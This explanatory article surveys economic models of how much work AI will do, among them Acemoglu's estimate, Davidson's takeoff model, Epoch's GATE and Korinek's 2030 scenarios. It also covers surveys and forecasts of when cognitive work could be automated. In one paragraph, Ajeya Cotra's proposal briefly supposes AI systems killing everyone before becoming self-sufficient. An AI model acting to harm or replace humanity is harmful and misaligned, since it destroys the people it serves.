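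In the model, people can lose their jobs gradually or suddenly. In one case, people and AI work in the same firm and AI slowly gets better at coding and writing. As its score rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its coders and writers from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another case, people and AI work in separate firms and AI's coordination improves. When it reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only ones, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

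This collapse happens because the human firms in the example are all alike and so share a single break-even point. The threshold for giant firms doesn't cause it, since it happens well before coordination reaches one. Real firms differ in their customers, costs and reputations, so AI rivals would probably overtake them at different times. A sudden collapse is most likely in an industry where many similar firms sell much the same service at much the same price, such as basic bookkeeping or translation.

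Imas and colleagues present these cases as scenarios, not forecasts. They chose the formulas to make the example concrete, and the model doesn't tie levels of coordination to dates. Even the gradual case could take only months if AI's skills improved by a tenth in that time. Estimating how fast either case would unfold would require regularly measuring how well AI agents work together, which Imas notes most benchmarks don't yet do.

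## Economic models that forecast from the share

Forecasting AI's effect on the economy requires a figure for the share of work AI will do and a rule for turning that share into output. Forecasters who agree on one can still reach very different results if they disagree on the other. Published models forecast anything from about 1% of extra output over ten years to growth of 30% a year.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

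In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates of how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. His formula multiplies the share of the economy's work on which firms use AI by the average cost saving on that work. If a task takes 5% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5%.

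The share is itself a product of two numbers, as *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings imply that about 20% of the economy's work is exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues found that 23% of exposed computer-vision work was worth automating. AI therefore affects

0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%

of the economy. Early trials suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs on a task. Labour makes up slightly more than half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%, and TFP rises by

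0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. GDP rises by more, perhaps 1%, because firms also invest more. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu's description of this as a "nontrivial, but modest effect".

The formula is a good approximation for small changes, so the more serious criticisms concern the inputs. The 23% is the weakest input because it describes firms that build their own vision systems, whereas most of the exposed tasks involve language. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs. The 88% is Svanberg and colleagues' figure for vision systems shared across the whole country, and 50% is close to Eloundou and colleagues' estimates for a language model with additional software.

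| Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Rise in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 88% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 88% | 28.8% | 12.7% |

The lower rows show that Acemoglu's result depends much more on his inputs than on his theory. They are not necessarily better forecasts, because 88% is also a figure for computer vision and firms may take longer than ten years to adopt AI.

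The cost saving is also doubtful, because it comes from trials of early AI assistants and the calculation holds it fixed for a decade. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most of the gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine keeps getting cheaper. *contra acemoglu on ai* also criticises Acemoglu for leaving out some of the ways AI could raise productivity, including by speeding up research and creating new tasks. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but he expects some of them to be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

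Other forecasters have kept the formula and changed the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could do 49% of the activities is counted as not exposed, so the share depends partly on the choice of threshold.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

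Acemoglu's calculation uses one share for a whole decade. The researcher Tom Davidson published a model in 2023 that instead estimates how fast the share could rise. He defined takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily do all of them.

"Readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and a firm could get it working with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This is close to the cost-effective share, but with a limit on set-up time. A task counts even if firms haven't yet switched to AI, so takeoff could end while people still do much of the work.

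The share depends on effective compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary by Anton Korinek, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would cover that gap in four years. Davidson's median was shorter, about three years, because in his model better AI attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and software.

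The result depends largely on the size of the gap, for which he had only indirect evidence. With steady tenfold growth each year, a 100-fold gap would take two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap would take eight.

The forecast is hard to score because nobody knows whether AI has passed the 20% mark. Observed exposure averaged 22% in cognitive occupations in late 2025, but that measure includes tasks on which Claude only assists people, and it doesn't account for whether the use is profitable. If AI passed the mark in mid-2026, Davidson's median would put the end of takeoff in mid-2029. Spending on computing has soared while AI still does only a small part of cognitive work. This is consistent with his model, but many other accounts of AI also predict heavy investment, and the spending can't be used to estimate the size of the gap.

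### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, connects the share to the rest of the economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, and these determine effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing.

One can write the rule for the share as

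share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / Δ

where C is the effective compute used in training, C₀ is the level at which the share starts to rise, f₀ is the share at that point, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases between there and full automation. With Davidson's numbers, f₀ is 20% and Δ is 4, so each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the share rises in a straight line. A smooth rise in GATE is therefore an assumption, not evidence that the real share will rise smoothly.

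In GATE too, the tasks still left to people limit total output. Within an automated task, the model adds together the labor of people and "digital workers". Users can choose whether displaced workers move freely to other tasks or never move.

Growth speeds up because AI lets an economy build workers as well as machines. Normally it can build only more machines, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Once AI can do every task, this limit largely disappears. When Epoch AI released the model, it reported growth of about 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years, and full automation within decades. It said that such results were hard to avoid by changing the settings.

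GATE does include some obstacles to growth. Building capital faster costs more per unit, according to the formula

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

where I is the amount of new capital, K is the existing stock, and a is a measure of how hard it is to build quickly. If a is 2 and K is $100 billion (invented numbers), adding $10 billion of capital in a year costs $11 billion, but adding $100 billion costs $200 billion. The model also allows for limits on energy and for land or natural resources that nobody can increase.

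GATE leaves out most of the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise, including regulation, liability rules and the years firms take to reorganise. In the model, the economy can use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it and there is computing power to run it. GATE also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so robots arrive on the same schedule as software. Its list of tasks is fixed, and data never run short.

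A "social planner" makes all the investment decisions for the good of everyone. The paper warns that this could substantially overstate growth, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and would invest less. One optional setting reduces the return the planner sees. Another makes investors unsure how automation will develop, including whether it might stall at some share below 100%.

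GATE could also understate growth, because it holds technology outside AI constant and doesn't let AI speed up ordinary research. Even so, the 30% figure is best read as what might happen if AI eventually did every task and very little slowed its adoption.

### Korinek and colleagues' scenarios

Korinek and colleagues treat what AI can do and how much people use it as separate inputs. Their model has five inputs for AI, starts with values for mid-2026, and runs to the beginning of 2030.

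| Input | Meaning | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Fraction of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| d | Fraction of instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a | Productivity gain on each instance done with AI, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| ψ | Fraction of AI's instances that it automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| ρ | New human tasks created per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

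All the values for 2030 are assumptions, though some are tied to data. The values of m span the range that looks feasible from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and the modest value of ρ matches an estimate for the United States from 1987 to 2017. A log gain of 0.45 means work becomes 57% more productive, or about 36% cheaper.

The share of all work that AI performs is m × d, which is 12% in the substantial scenario. To find the rise in TFP, the paper multiplies this by the gain per instance and by labour's share of the economy, 60%:

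0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3% higher than it would have been without AI (2.9% using the exact version of the formula). This is essentially Acemoglu's multiplication with different numbers. It doesn't matter here whether AI automates the work or assists with it, because the cost of an instance falls by the same amount either way.

GDP rises by much more than 3%, because automated tasks need computers and other capital. The capital stock in the substantial scenario is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, and the extra capital accounts for more than half of the 8.3% rise in GDP.

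| Start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all work | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI's share of cognitive work | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
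| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The second row follows from the first because cognitive occupations account for 62.4% of work. In the extreme scenario, 30 / 62.4 is 48%, so even there AI performs slightly less than half of cognitive work in 2030. By the performed share, AGI would not have arrived, although the economy would be growing more than three times as fast as it did at the height of the dot-com boom. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, describes AI in this scenario as better than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks. That refers to what AI can do; in the scenario, AI affects 80% of cognitive tasks but performs only 60% of the instances of those tasks.

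The paper assumes that m and d follow S-shaped curves, so AI's share of cognitive work can rise steeply but can't jump. In the extreme scenario, it goes from about 2% in mid-2026 to 12% at the start of 2028, 27% at the start of 2029 and 48% at the start of 2030.

### Who gains in the scenarios

The effects on workers depend on assumptions about the labour and capital markets as well as on the share. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while everyone else's are 33.6% higher because their labour has become scarce. If wages adjusted instantly, cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 3% higher, but 24% would be unemployed.

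The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain ranges from 21% to 43% depending on that assumption, but the average wage ranges from 9% below its level without AI to 30% above it. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and workers get less of the gain.

Workers' total income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, because they get 45% of an economy that is a third larger. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, says this supports his view that a falling labour share need not mean lower labour income. He also thinks the paper makes adjustment look too hard. Over ten years, accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses instead, so nobody has to change occupation. This is a reasonable point about the long run, but he concedes that it won't help much by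 2030.

### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial one, though it is the middle one, is not a central forecast. The paper comes from Anthropic's institute, and Anthropic, an AI developer, has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. That interest is less of a concern than it would be for a bare prediction, because the equations and assumptions are public and anyone can change the inputs. Many outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, also commented on a draft. Some thought the extreme case was more of a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show.

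The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. AI also has only a small effect on research in the model. Research spending is a fraction of GDP, so a richer economy does more research, but the resulting ideas don't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, and contrast it with the explosive growth in a 2026 model by Korinek, Davidson and others.

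Other omissions could make the scenarios too optimistic. People who lose their jobs might spend less, which could cost other people their jobs, but the model doesn't include this effect. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises and political opposition, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out.

### How much of the disagreement is about the share

| Model | Share | Where the share comes from | Result | Most important assumption |
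|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of the economy within ten years | Exposure ratings and vision costs | TFP up 0.66% | Few exposed tasks are worth automating |
| Davidson | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Effective compute | About three years (median) | A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute |
| GATE | Rises towards 100% of all tasks | Effective compute, which depends on investment | About 30% growth a year | AI can eventually do every task, with little delay in using it |
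| Korinek and colleagues | 4%, 12% or 30% of all work in 2030 | Scenario assumptions | GDP up 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% | How much AI can do and how widely people use it |

Acemoglu's estimate is very close to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. AI does 4.6% of the work in Acemoglu's estimate and 4% in the scenario, and TFP rises by about 0.7% in both. The main difference is that Acemoglu allows ten years for this, while the scenario reaches these figures by 2030.

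The modest and extreme scenarios differ in the share and in all the other inputs about AI. Combining the share from one scenario with the other inputs from the other scenario separates the effect of the share from the effect of the rest. The table uses a simplified version of the model, in which displaced workers find new jobs at once and AI has no effect on research, so GDP rises by 43% in the last cell rather than 32%.

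| Rise in GDP by 2030 | Modest gains, automation and new tasks | Extreme gains, automation and new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs 4% of work | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| AI performs 30% of work | 13% | 43% |

Raising only the share increases the effect on GDP about eightfold, while changing only the other inputs increases it less than threefold. Most of the difference between these two scenarios therefore comes from how much work AI does in each by 2030.

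Acemoglu's and GATE's forecasts would differ even if both assumed that AI's share of the work was 100%. If AI did all the work but saved only 14.4% of the cost of doing it, Acemoglu's formula would give a single rise of about 14%. GATE predicts roughly twice that every year, because its digital workers keep multiplying and part of what they produce pays for more of them. To forecast growth, someone who expected AI to do every task would still have to decide whether it would do them slightly more cheaply than people or make labour almost unlimited.

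Davidson's model mainly forecasts how fast the share of tasks AI could do will rise, so it is compatible with a wide range of paths for output. If his three-year takeoff began in 2026, AI could do every cognitive task before 2030, whereas in the extreme scenario AI affects 80% of them by then. GDP might still rise no faster than in that scenario if firms were slow to use the new abilities.

Measurements of the share could soon rule out some of these forecasts. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. In the paper's modest scenario, AI performs about 4% of cognitive work at the start of 2028, compared with 12% in the extreme one. Telling the two scenarios apart would require better data than exist now, since AI's estimated share in mid-2026 ranges from 1% to 4.5% under reasonable guesses about how often people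 use it.

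## Surveys and dated forecasts of when most cognitive work could be automated

Published forecasts give even odds of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2028 to 2116. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from asking about different thresholds. If the share of tasks that machines do better and more cheaply than people rises gradually, it passes 50%, 90% and 99% in different years, so a forecaster could consistently give a different date for each.

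To use invented numbers, suppose machines are ahead of people on 20% of cognitive tasks today, or one task for every four on which people are ahead, and that this ratio doubles at regular intervals.

| Share of tasks on which machines are ahead | Ratio doubles every year | Ratio doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 5 years | 16 years |
| 99% | 9 years | 26 years |
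| 99.9% | 12 years | 36 years |

The dates for "most tasks" and "nearly every task" are ten years apart in the first case and thirty in the second. The share never reaches exactly 100% in either case, so a forecaster asked about every task could not give a date.

### Every task or every occupation

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered.

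One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both definitions include physical work, so the answers are not forecasts about cognitive work alone.

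The 1,714 answers about tasks implied a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 answers about occupations implied a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. (These are not medians in the usual sense. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.)

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before the release of GPT-5. Their combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. AI Impacts sent the survey to 19,874 email addresses. About 10% of recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues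 from which the survey draws its participants.

The gap between the two dates is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before people estimated when all occupations could be automated, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

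That last step seems the most likely cause, because it makes people picture the hardest case before they answer, whereas "every task" may make them think of a typical one. At least 940 of those who answered the task question did not answer the occupation question, so most of them had no chance to notice a conflict.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, which is 2040 counting from 2023. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive by given years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057.

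Another result supports the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years implied by the question about tasks and far from the 93 implied by the question about occupations.

### Panels, prediction sites and trackers

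The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. In spring 2026, it asked whether most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

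- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Its computing costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

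News reports tend to quote 2050 without the condition. Combining the experts' medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by around 2057 or 2058, though medians from different people don't combine exactly.

The cost limit is higher than the break-even point. If a lawyer reviews a contract for $120, an AI that needed $600 of computing to do it would still qualify, though no employer would use it. The rest of the definition is strict, because falling short in a single occupation would delay AGI. The panel's date is therefore a poor guide to when machines will be cheaper at most cognitive work, which could happen well before AI is better at all of it.

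Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well at school-level mathematics and at interpreting ambiguous sentences, and play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The head of FutureSearch's tracker complains in the thread on frontpage that a major AGI question depends on that game. The stronger system must pass a longer Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car.

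These criteria are easier to check than the panel's. But a system could meet all of them without being cheaper than a person at any job, so the dates are little help in estimating what share of work could be automated.

FutureSearch's tracker plots forecasts of when most purely cognitive labour will be automatable. It includes researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, so it shows how each person's view changed. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Over a longer period, FutureSearch sees three phases, in which dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, later while xAI, Meta and Google were setting the pace, and earlier again once Anthropic was. People who repeatedly publish dates for AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the dates.

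| Forecast | Threshold | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Top-tenth performance in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
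| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the result fits the pattern of looser definitions producing earlier dates. This definition doesn't require AI to beat anyone's best work, cover every occupation or cost less than a person.

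### What US adults expect by 2030

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare public expectations with their own scenarios. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks, from easiest to hardest in respondents' view, were writing routine business emails, keeping a small business's books, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, carrying out and publishing a scientific study, running a small online business with no employees, and making a Nobel-level discovery.

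| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| A small online business | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it regularly for 40% of the tasks it could do. They thought it would cut the time for a suitable task by a third and do about half of its work alone. They expected someone displaced by AI to need eight months to find a job in a new occupation, when finding a job usually takes three.

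To put these answers into their model, Korinek and colleagues treat all eight tasks as 95% of knowledge work. Six tasks are then 71%, and using AI for 40% of that gives 28%. By this calculation, the public expects AI to perform about 28% of cognitive work by 2030, which is between the paper's substantial and extreme scenarios. The conversion is rough because the eight tasks are not a representative sample of work. Bookkeeping and Nobel-level research each count as one eighth, although far more people do bookkeeping.

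People expect much less automation when asked about their own jobs. In *The AI expectations gap*, the follow-up by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), only 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. The average estimate was 28% of working hours, according to Tecnoandroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Part of the difference is that many people work with their hands. People may also see the difficult parts of their own jobs more clearly than those of a bookkeeper's job.

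The follow-up put the same questions to 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published both surveys. They expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do 75% of their own work, measured in hours, and 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery by then. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now and disagreed mostly about how fast it will improve. About a quarter of each thought AI could already carry out and publish a scientific study, but nine in ten employees expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

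Anthropic's employees have seen AI change their own work, but they have a financial interest in AI's success and do the kind of work AI does best. Even among Americans in computing, engineering and science, the average estimate was only 33% of their work, or 40% among those who regularly used AI. Public opinion may be moving toward the employees' view. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that in September, 44% of adults expected the Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier.

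Claude's users, too, expect automation sooner than the public does. More than a third of about 9,700 users thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, according to *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* in The New Indian Express. They had chosen to use AI, so their work probably suits it.

### Forecasts that date one threshold and derive the rest

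The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, first forecasts when AI will be able to take over the programming in AI research. It then estimates how much faster research would go from that point, and uses that estimate to forecast when AI will outperform people at everything else.

The original threshold was a "superhuman coder", defined partly by an AI company's ability to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has research engineers. The definition therefore includes cost as well as skill. The project's more recent forecasts use a similar threshold, the "automated coder".

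This approach makes sense if AI research accelerates itself, because the first threshold then determines when most of the others are reached. But if automated coders arrive on time and research is still limited by computing power or human judgement, all the later dates could be wrong by many years. A forecaster who expected office work to move to AI task by task would have little use for the coding date.

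AI could be almost at even this narrow threshold or some way off, depending on the measure used. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, and reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that in August AI was doing only 26% of Anthropic's research and development with no more than high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

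The same paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do AI research projects that take people months. That is 14 years before AI Impacts' date for every task. Someone could believe both forecasts if they didn't expect automated research to speed up the automation of everything else.

### How the forecasts have fared

None of the main thresholds has a settled outcome yet, so forecasters can be judged only on smaller questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts look too cautious on one of these. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results at 3.1 hours.

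The experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, whereas time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Extending that trend would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year and eight-hour tasks in early 2027. The median forecasts for eight-hour tasks were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

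AI Impacts' surveys have a more mixed history. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, so the 2016 dates look too early by the standards of the 2023 respondents. The date for machines doing every task barely moved from 2016 to 2022, then became 13 years earlier in 2023 and another five years earlier in the following survey. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been adjusting too slowly, but the revisions since 2022 may all reflect the sudden success of language models, and a single surprise is weak evidence of a lasting bias.

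Forecasts of AI use have been more accurate than forecasts of benchmark progress. US firms' adoption of AI by mid-2025 matched their plans at the start of the year. Correcting experts' forecasts for their tendency to underestimate benchmark progress might therefore improve predictions of what AI can do without improving predictions of how much work it does.

### Whether a date means much

Suppose two forecasters both say that AI will be able to do most cognitive work more cheaply than people by 2035. One expects the share to be 45% in 2034, and the other expects 5%. They give the same date but disagree about how suddenly the change will come, which matters to governments and workers. A date is more useful when crossing the threshold changes what happens next, as automating AI research might.

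Researchers can instead choose a year and ask forecasters what AI will be able to do by then. One survey gave 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters written scenarios for 2030. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists on average gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress, with semi-autonomous research laboratories and high-quality AI-written novels, and 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as a chief executive. Each scenario combines several abilities, so if AI could do the research but not run a company, it would be unclear which scenario had come true.

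Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed in January 2026 to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population" instead of AGI. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this target because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" differently. It also bears directly on her main concern, because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

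Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (80% of 25%), even though AGI requires no robots or factories. Better definitions would therefore clarify how much of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than what the terms mean, but some disagreement would remain.

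Self-sufficiency has drawbacks as a way to track the automation of cognitive work. The last obstacle to it might be physical work, such as mining quartz or repairing power lines, long after AI had taken over most office work. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots are common, but nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining people are. Nobody could settle this by experiment without removing those people.

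### Wording a question about the share

Forecasting the share itself would remove the need to choose a threshold. The question might read: "Of the hours that US workers spent on cognitive tasks in 2025, what percentage went to tasks that AI can do acceptably in December 2030 at a lower all-in cost than a person?" Forecasters would give a range of percentages for each of several years, such as 2028, 2030 and 2035. Their answers would also show when they expect the share to reach 50% or 90%.

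To resolve the question, somebody would have to settle the following in advance:

- **The tasks.** Researchers could draw 1,000 at random from workers' records of how they spent their time in 2025, with longer tasks and more common ones more likely to be chosen. They would have to keep the examples secret so that developers couldn't train on them.
- **The standard.** The managers or clients who normally receive the work would judge several instances of each task without knowing who had done them, and human work would have to meet the same minimum.
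- **The cost.** The researchers would spread set-up costs over the number of instances a typical firm handles in a year.
- **The judge.** An independent body would run the test with whatever AI was on sale that month and publish the results by a fixed date.

With a sample of 1,000 tasks, the result would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a share of 30% from one of 45%. The test would be expensive because most of the cost would be human time, and like any fixed list of tasks, it would miss new kinds of work.

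A separate question could cover how much of this work AI actually does. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a similar question. Portfolio reports that its experts' median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public's is 10%. Regular surveys of workers could resolve the question. It would be more useful for tracking AGI if it separately covered the hours of work people had handed over to AI entirely.
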